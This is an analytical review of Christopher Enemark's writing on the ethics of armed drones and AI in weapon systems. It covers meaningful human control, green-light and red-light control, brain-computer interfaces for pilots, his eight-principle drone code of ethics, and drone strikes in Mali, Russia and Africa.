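Enemark took a different approach, partly because diplomats repeatedly stalled over the word "autonomous". The US government applies it to any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which includes some existing weapons. Britain has reserved it for a system that can understand "higher-level intent", which probably means only very sophisticated future AI. A British minister could therefore promise never to build an autonomous weapon and still buy one that the US government would call autonomous. Enemark calls the American definition narrow in his book but broad in his later evidence to Parliament.

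Enemark prefers to ask which functions of a weapon system a military gives to AI. He calls this devolved violence, by analogy with the United Kingdom, where the central government has handed health and education to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but kept defence. The US Air Force divides a strike into six steps: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing a weapon, firing and assessing the damage. AI could take over some of these steps and not others. Enemark has no serious objection to a drone that lands itself, but he is concerned about the critical functions, which are selecting a target and engaging it.

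Some writers, including the roboticist Ron Arkin, would welcome AI even there. Arkin has argued that machines could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, because they would not kill out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge. If that is right, a state might even have a duty to use them. Enemark finds the argument attractive but raises several objections. Even if AI made each attack cleaner, it might speed up fighting so much that wars escalate before anyone can stop them, and more people could die overall. He also objects that the comparison is with soldiers at their worst, when states could try to improve soldiers' conduct. If that conduct got worse, the standard for machines would fall too.

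These answers show that the benefit is uncertain. If it turned out to be real, Enemark would have to rely on his other argument, that AI cannot be a moral agent at all. Software might recognise a rifle, but it would not be judging who is carrying it and why. To weigh civilian lives against a military objective, it would have to assign numbers to both, although they have no common measure. A soldier may spare an enemy whom the rules allow him to kill, or disobey an order that is plainly wrong. Enemark thinks such acts depend on lived experience, which a machine lacks.

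Enemark's point about numbers is weaker than it looks, because human commanders have no common measure either. AI models can also now interpret a scene in far more detail than software that only looks for the shape of a rifle. His point about responsibility is that nobody can meaningfully blame or punish an AI system for killing the wrong person, and this doesn't depend on how capable the system is. But if a civilian dies who would have survived under the system's control, one might reasonably question whether having someone to blame was worth his life. Enemark replies that the loss to morality is certain and the humanitarian gain only possible.

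Enemark is more sceptical of a popular argument on his own side. Sparrow has compared killing people with robots to mutilating their corpses, arguing that both show extreme disrespect. Enemark doubts that a death caused by AI is any less dignified than other violent deaths.

### When human control is meaningful

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2014. It expresses the idea that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his written evidence of March 2023 to a House of Lords committee, gave five indicators that control is meaningful:

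- People control the critical functions.
- They have time to check what the AI has done and override it.
- They do not trust the AI too much, whether from complacency or because they have more information than they can handle. Overtrust probably contributed to incidents in which operators of the Patriot air defence system failed to correct it when it mistook friendly aircraft for enemies.
- If something goes wrong, it is fair to blame the person in charge. A scapegoat who could not have understood or stopped the system doesn't count.
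- The designers have built human control into the system. If an operator can hand a critical function to AI by flicking a switch, someone under pressure probably will.

The book has a sixth indicator, which is that people avoid thinking of the AI as human.

Enemark's example of inadequate control is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. Because it destroys itself, it falls outside the project's own definition of an armed drone. Its designers limited how long and where it can fly, and it attacks only radar installations. But it needs no link to an operator, and apparently it can't always be called off if a person walks up to the radar. An artillery shell can't be called back either, but it lands soon after someone has chosen the target. A Harpy may find its target long after launch, when different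 people are nearby.

For other weapons, Enemark distinguishes two kinds of human control. Under "green-light" control, the AI may recommend a target, but the weapon cannot fire until a human approves. Under "red-light" control, the weapon attacks within a set time unless a human stops it. In the evidence, he says the choice between them depends on whether the target is a person or an object and whether the surroundings are "cluttered" with civilians and friendly forces. In the book, he adds the purpose of the attack as a third factor and works through fifteen combinations for armed drones.

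| Surroundings and target | To attack | To defend the drone | To defend people |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, few bystanders, objects | Red light | Red light | Red light |
| War, few bystanders, people | Green light | Green light | Red light, with extra time to intervene |
| War, many bystanders, objects | Green light | Red light, with extra time to intervene | Red light |
| War, many bystanders, people | Never | Green light | Green light |
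| Policing, people | Never | Never | Green light |

Enemark's rule would therefore allow a drone over open sea to shoot down an incoming missile unless its operator intervened. It would not allow AI to help select people for an offensive strike in a crowded city, even if a human approved every shot. He bases this demanding restriction partly on the delay of several seconds in a satellite link, which wouldn't affect a small drone operated from nearby. His other reason, that people trust AI too much, applies at any range. It also undermines green-light control generally, because an operator who approves every recommendation has little control.

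Armed forces will probably dislike the conditions, because they want AI partly so that drones can react faster than people and keep fighting when an enemy jams the link. Enemark wants people to have time to intervene, and he says a drone under red-light control must stop its attack if the link fails.

Enemark made four recommendations to the Lords committee. He said the government should bring its definition of an autonomous system closer to the one used by the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross. He also said it should leave moral decisions to humans and not describe AI as a moral agent. His third and fourth recommendations were that it should write a specific concept of meaningful human control into its defence AI policy, and work out what that control requires for each kind of weapon. The Ministry of Defence had already said in 2022 that the level of human control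 would vary with the context, so in these last two he was mostly asking it to be more precise.

### Pilots, wingmen and brain implants

Enemark returned to the problem of time in his 2025 article *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*. "Loyal Wingman" drones are armed, use AI and fly alongside a crewed fighter jet. The US Air Force has envisaged up to five of them with each jet. The pilot would give them general instructions rather than steer them. Enemark sees a moral advantage in having the human so close. Signals arrive a little sooner than they would by satellite and are harder for an enemy to jam, so the pilot has a better chance of stopping an attack if a civilian appears.

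But the pilot is also fighting a battle, and if the drones sent possible targets in quick succession, the pilot might not notice that one was a civilian aircraft. An executive at the arms manufacturer Raytheon reportedly suggested in 2022 that pilots might send drones close to an enemy position and "have them just fire at will". American and British policies call for an "appropriate" human role, but that is hard to guarantee if the machines work faster than a person can think.

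Some military researchers hope to solve this with brain-computer interfaces, devices on or inside the head that read signals from the brain and send data back to it. Pilots have long taken drugs to stay alert, from Benzedrine in the Second World War to modafinil more recently. A brain-computer interface might speed up a pilot's exchange of information with a machine, which a drug can't do. Enemark accepts that it could let a pilot stop a mistaken attack sooner, but rejects it for two reasons.

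One worry concerns captured pilots. Soldiers may not normally kill a prisoner, because a prisoner is no longer a threat. But a pilot with a surgical implant might still be able to summon a drone strike from a cell. If the captors could not jam the signal, they might feel entitled to kill the pilot or remove the device by force, and might start treating every captured pilot as a suspect. The worry is serious for implants, but it doesn't apply to a device worn on the head, which the captors could take off.

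The other reason applies to both kinds of device. If a drone's AI sends information straight into the pilot's brain, the pilot may stop experiencing it as something separate that could be wrong. Enemark fears that overriding the AI would then no longer make sense to the pilot, who would follow the machine while supposedly supervising it. Researchers at the RAND Corporation have predicted the opposite, that such interfaces could become the only way for people to keep up with machines and stay involved in decisions. Nobody has flown a fighter this way, so neither side can know yet, though Enemark's points about overtrust give some support to his fear.

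He concludes that states should keep requiring that pilots be able to control these drones without having their brains altered. If the drones become too fast for that, meeting the requirement would mean slowing them down or grounding them, and an air force that expects to fight China will not want to do either.

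## A code of ethics for drone users and the test of Ukraine, 2022 to 2024

The DRONETHICS team had promised recommendations for policymakers. In 2023 Enemark published the main one, a one-page model code of ethics for anyone who uses armed drones. Governments had agreed in 2016 that armed drones should be "used responsibly", and he wanted the code to explain what that should mean.

### The 2016 declaration

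On 5 October 2016 the US State Department published a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones, supported by 44 countries. The signatories affirmed that international law applies to these aircraft and called for more openness about sales. *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (Jensen, 2016) reported that 48 countries had signed by the end of the month. China and Israel, which both supplied drones, had not signed, nor had France. The number of signatories later reached 53.

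A department spokesman called the declaration a "first step" and said talks on specific standards would begin the following spring, according to AIN's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016). Nicholas (2016) reported in *Defense News* that the department had also planned a voluntary code of conduct for countries that export and import armed drones.

Little came of these plans. Nineteen non-government organisations warned in September 2017 that the new standards might be "too low". Their joint statement, Amnesty International's *The development of international standards on the export and subsequent use* (2017), asked for clear commitments, a process for reviewing whether states kept them, and a shared definition of "responsible use" at least as strict as existing law.

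In 2013 a UN special rapporteur, Ben Emmerson, asked governments to state their views on eight disputed legal questions about drone strikes. None had formally answered by February 2017, according to *Increasing Transparency, Oversight and Accountability of Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In *A code of ethics for drone users* (2023), Enemark found that diplomats had made almost no progress on defining "responsible". He cited Agnès Callamard's 2020 suggestion that academics and civil society should help define it.

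In London in March 2022, Enemark discussed the idea of a code with representatives of seven non-government organisations. Thompson Chengeta and Lindsay Clark also contributed ideas, but he wrote the resulting policy brief, *Towards an Armed Drone Code of Ethics* (2023), himself. The code is meant for drone operators and police officers, but he thanks none of them in the brief.

### Why a code and not a treaty

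In the brief, Enemark reduces the project's findings to six moral problems that armed drones can expose or make worse:

- unjust decisions to use violence abroad;
- indiscriminate or disproportionate ways of fighting;
- excessive force by police;
- punishment without a court;
- moral injury to people who kill;
- inadequate human control over weapons.

The law already covers much of this, but Enemark considers obeying it only the minimum. He chose a code mainly because governments can adopt one much faster than they can negotiate a treaty. Individual operators and private organisations can also adopt a code, whereas only states make treaties. A code can be short enough to remember, each country can adapt it, and it may eventually lead to binding rules. His models include the Association for Computing Machinery's code for computing professionals and a Dutch code on biosecurity.

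### The eight principles

The first five principles apply to every use of an armed drone, the sixth only to war, and the last two only to policing.

1. Binary Classification restricts armed drones to armed conflict and law enforcement. It is aimed at strikes that are neither, where it is unclear which law, if any, protects the target. In his commentary Enemark limits law enforcement to a state's own territory, so the principle would forbid killing a suspect abroad outside a war.
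2. Human Agency requires meaningful human control over the selection and engagement of targets, so that there is always someone to hold responsible for a wrongful killing. It would forbid giving these functions to AI that nobody could check and stop in time.
3. Operator Discretion allows an operator to refuse to fire, even after a commander has authorised the strike, if the operator reasonably believes the killing would be wrong. It addresses moral injury, and the pressure on an operator whose superiors are watching the same video. It would forbid forcing an operator to go ahead.
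4. Urgent Other-Defence permits a strike only to protect someone who faces an immediate threat of death or serious injury. Enemark thinks it is hard to treat a person who is not harming anyone, or about to, as a threat. The principle would forbid killing people for what they might do at some unknown time, and it would also forbid executions.
5. High Transparency requires states to publish where, why and how they use armed drones, and with what effects, keeping back only what an operation needs to succeed. Drones are easy to use secretly, and a government that can deny a strike may escape blame for it. This principle would keep armed drones away from intelligence agencies such as the CIA.
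6. Combined Arms requires armed forces to use drones only alongside ground troops, crewed ships or crewed aircraft. It addresses the temptation of easy war. The principle would forbid a campaign by drones alone.
7. Equal Assessor lets police use an armed drone only if its operator can judge a threat as well as an armed officer at the scene could. It addresses the risk that an officer watching through a camera will misjudge a suspect. According to the commentary, it would forbid armed drones wherever police could physically put an officer on the scene.
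8. Graduated Response forbids police to use a lethal weapon on a drone unless milder measures have failed or would fail. It addresses the risk that police with only a drone would kill too soon. The commentary adds that officers sent to the scene should make the first attempt to end the threat.

The commentaries on the two policing principles are hard to combine. Under one, police may use an armed drone only where no officer can be present, while under the other, officers should be there first. An emergency with a sniper on a tower and police at the bottom who cannot reach the top could meet both conditions, but few others would.

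Human Agency raises a similar difficulty. Enemark says in his commentary that a human must be "indispensable" to the working of the critical functions, but in *Moralities of Drone Violence* he accepts "red-light" control for some attacks, in which the weapon fires unless someone stops it. It's not obvious that a person is indispensable if the attack goes ahead when they do nothing.

In November 2023 he published a shorter version for armed forces, *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones* (Enemark, 2023). It keeps Combined Arms, Urgent Other-Defence, Operator Discretion, Human Agency and High Transparency. He had an obvious reason to drop the two policing principles, but it is odd that he also dropped Binary Classification, since armed forces have carried out some of the strikes it was meant to prevent.

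### Two strikes under the code

Enemark's brief does not test the code on a real strike, so the following application is not his. In December 2019, French commandos were searching a forest in central Mali after a battle when men on motorbikes attacked them. A Reaper drone and a patrol of crewed Mirage jets opened fire in support, and seven of the attackers died in the operation, according to a French military statement reported by The Jordan Times. This was France's first drone strike, and it came two days after the first test launch. The defence minister, Florence Parly, called the drones "protectors for our troops", TRT World reported.

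If the French account is accurate, the strike meets most of the code. France was fighting an armed conflict. The commandos were in immediate danger, and both ground troops and crewed aircraft took part. France also announced the strike within days, but this met only part of the High Transparency requirement, because outsiders had to rely on France's word about who died. The reports do not show whether the Reaper's crew could have refused to fire.

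By contrast, the killing of Jamal al-Badawi in Yemen eleven months earlier fails Binary Classification and Urgent Other-Defence, because it took place outside any armed conflict and far from any fighting. It also fails Combined Arms unless other American forces were taking part. The code clearly separates the two strikes, but the Mali strike was already easy to defend. It is harder to judge whether the code is right about the many wartime attacks that fall between these two cases.

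### What the code would cost its users

The law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack enemy combatants who threaten nobody at the time, but Urgent Other-Defence would forbid drones from doing so. A drone could not bomb a barracks at night, though a crewed jet lawfully could. An air force that accepted this rule might send the jet instead, which would kill the same soldiers and also endanger the pilot. Enemark could answer that danger to pilots makes governments hesitate, which is the idea behind Combined Arms. But that is a reason to require some risk in a war, not to forbid drones from attacking a particular target.

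The rule also fits badly with his book. Many of the book's rules on human control are for drones that attack or that defend themselves. The code would normally forbid both, so those rules would rarely apply.

Another strike in Mali shows how easily a force could avoid the code. In January 2021 a French Reaper watched a gathering over several days, and two crewed Mirages then dropped three bombs on it. UN investigators concluded that the gathering was a wedding and that the strike killed 19 civilians, as Drone Wars UK's *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* recounts. France denies that any civilians were killed. The drone didn't fire, so the code would apply only if "use" includes watching. Enemark holds that the moral problems don't come from drones as such. If he is right, a code for one kind of aircraft will miss some of those problems.

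Binary Classification leaves no room for Daniel Brunstetter's "force short of war". Suppose kidnappers in a foreign country are about to kill their hostages, the local police can't reach them and there is no war. A drone strike might save the hostages, and it would satisfy Urgent Other-Defence. Binary Classification's wording about a "law enforcement purpose" might allow the strike, but the commentary would not, because it limits law enforcement to a state's own territory.

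The principle is also easy to evade, because no independent authority decides whether a war exists. It could give governments even more reason to call their violence war.

Nobody enforces the code either. The organisations that signed the 2017 statement had wanted a way to review states' conduct, and the brief does not provide one. UNIDIR saw a related weakness in the expert manuals that apply the laws of war to naval and cyber warfare. The manuals, which lawyers wrote on their own initiative, clarified the rules but lacked the "buy-in" that comes from negotiation between governments. Enemark's code has the same weakness. It might still help an operator who wants to refuse a strike or a minister drafting a policy, but the governments most likely to adopt it are probably those that already show some restraint.

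### Ukrainian drones over Russia

In October 2023 Christian Nikolaus Braun, who had contributed to the project's edited volume, brought academics and military practitioners together in London to discuss the war in Ukraine. Braun's *Introduction* (2024) presents the resulting essays, including Enemark's *Returning the War to Russia* (2024), which is about drone attacks inside Russia.

On 30 July 2023 two drones crashed into office buildings in Moscow. Ukraine did not claim responsibility, but President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the war was returning to Russia's "symbolic centres and military bases", which he called "absolutely fair". Enemark asks whether such attacks would be fair. He assumes for the sake of argument that the Ukrainian government was behind them, although independent groups may have launched some.

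Enemark thinks attacks on military bases would probably satisfy the principle of discrimination, because they reduce Russia's ability to use force. They might also make Russia move air defences back from the front. Deliberate attacks on "symbolic centres" would be wrong if these were not military targets, since civilians pose no military threat. Russia started the war unjustly and has apparently often attacked Ukrainian civilians on purpose, but he argues that neither fact permits Ukraine to target Russian civilians.

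Enemark is answering the view that those who start a war are to blame for all its horrors, which some of Ukraine's supporters came close to expressing. In late December 2023 Russian missiles and drones killed 39 people in Ukrainian cities, and a large drone attack on the Russian city of Belgorod then reportedly killed 20. A British envoy told the UN Security Council that anyone looking to blame someone for Russian deaths should start with President Vladimir Putin. Enemark compares this with General William Sherman's attitude when he burned Atlanta in 1864. If this view were right, the side with the better cause could fight with less restraint. Enemark does not accuse Ukraine of trying to kill civilians in Belgorod. Unnamed Ukrainian officials said they had aimed only at military sites, and he considers it too early to know whether civilians were targeted.

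He also considers whether bombing could turn Russians against the war. He objects that this would treat the people killed as a mere means to an end, and he doubts it would work. In 2022 alone, Russia imprisoned more than 20,000 people for opposing the war, so frightened civilians could do little to change their government's mind. British bombing in the Second World War stiffened German civilians' resolve, and drone strikes might similarly strengthen Russians' support for Putin. Angry retaliation could also escalate the war and eventually draw in states with nuclear weapons.

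The conclusion that Ukraine may not deliberately attack civilians is sound but not very controversial. Enemark does not discuss targets that are harder to judge, such as a refinery that supplies both the army and the public. He also warns about escalation mainly from attacks on cities, although an attack on a nuclear bomber base could be more provocative than one on an office block.

In *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, McMahan argues more broadly that the risk of nuclear escalation may make it wrong for Ukraine to pursue all its just goals. He also thinks some Russian civilians are liable to some harms, which helps to justify economic sanctions. That doesn't make them liable to bombing, so he and Enemark need not disagree on this point.

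### The drones the code leaves out

Enemark does not apply his code in the article on Ukraine, and it would have been difficult to reconcile with his apparent acceptance of attacks on bases. Many of the drones that reach Russia are one-way weapons, which the code excludes by definition, but the reasoning behind Urgent Other-Defence still applies to them. If it is wrong for a Reaper to kill soldiers at a distant base who are not about to harm anyone, it is hard to see why it would be acceptable for a one-way drone to do so. A bomber preparing to attack Kyiv would be an immediate threat, but much of what a base contains would not. Perhaps Enemark means only that attacks on bases are discriminate, in which case they could still be wrong for another reason, but he gives no sign of thinking that they are.

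Ukraine did use reusable armed drones early in the war, when its Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2s attacked advancing Russian columns. There have been few if any sightings of them since August 2022, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). Small drones that an operator flies into a target largely replaced them. Shekhovtsov, in *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, attributes 70 to 80 per cent of casualties on both sides to drones of all kinds.

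Some of the code's principles would suit these weapons well. The Washington Examiner's *Russia’s drone invasion and the grim realities of remote combat* (2026) describes footage of a drone entering a building and exploding beside a man cowering in a corner. The operator of such a drone sees the victim at least as closely as a Reaper crew does, so the reason for letting a crew member refuse applies equally to the operator. High Transparency would be more awkward, because Ukraine has rarely acknowledged its attacks inside Russia, partly to avoid alarming its allies. Urgent Other-Defence would be almost impossible to follow on a front line where both armies hunt individual soldiers all day. A code for this war would need a broader definition and a weaker fourth principle.

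### Uptake and the spread of armed drones

Enemark recommended that commanders distribute the code, operators discuss it with colleagues and states write it into national policy. The University of Southampton lists the project's publications on its website but names no government, armed force or police service that has adopted the code. The Australian air force posted Enemark's article *A Code of Ethics for Drone Users* on its air power website's blog, but the blog accepts outside contributions, so this was not an endorsement.

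Meanwhile more states have acquired the kind of drone that the code does cover. In the 2023 brief Enemark cited figures from Drone Wars UK, a British organisation that campaigns against armed drones, showing that 19 states had carried out strikes with them, 29 had imported them and six had programmes to develop them. Drone Wars UK's *States With MALE-type Armed Drones* (2024) lists 22 states that had carried out strikes by February 2024. MALE (medium altitude, long endurance) drones are large reusable aircraft such as the Reaper and the TB2. Drone Wars UK counted 34 states with armed MALE drones in March 2023 and 54 in November 2026, although growth has slowed since the end of 2023.

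Police use of armed drones is a less distant prospect than it was when Enemark wrote. Albania's prime minister said the country's TB2s would help the police until it needed them for defence. In June 2026 people saw them over a region with protests against a planned resort, though Drone Wars UK does not report any attacks by them.

The worst harm from large drones has recently been in Africa. Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery* reports that military drone strikes killed at least 943 civilians in six African countries between November 2021 and November 2024. In April 2026 the Nigerian air force attacked what it called a terrorist enclave near the village of Jilli, and local and human rights organisations say at least 100 civilians died.

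The law already forbids attacks on civilians, and a voluntary code is unlikely to restrain a government that ignores the law. High Transparency might do the most good in such cases if governments accepted it, because it is becoming harder to find out who is responsible for a strike. In October 2026 Niger accused Chad of a drone attack that killed two civilians on its territory, and Chad denied it.
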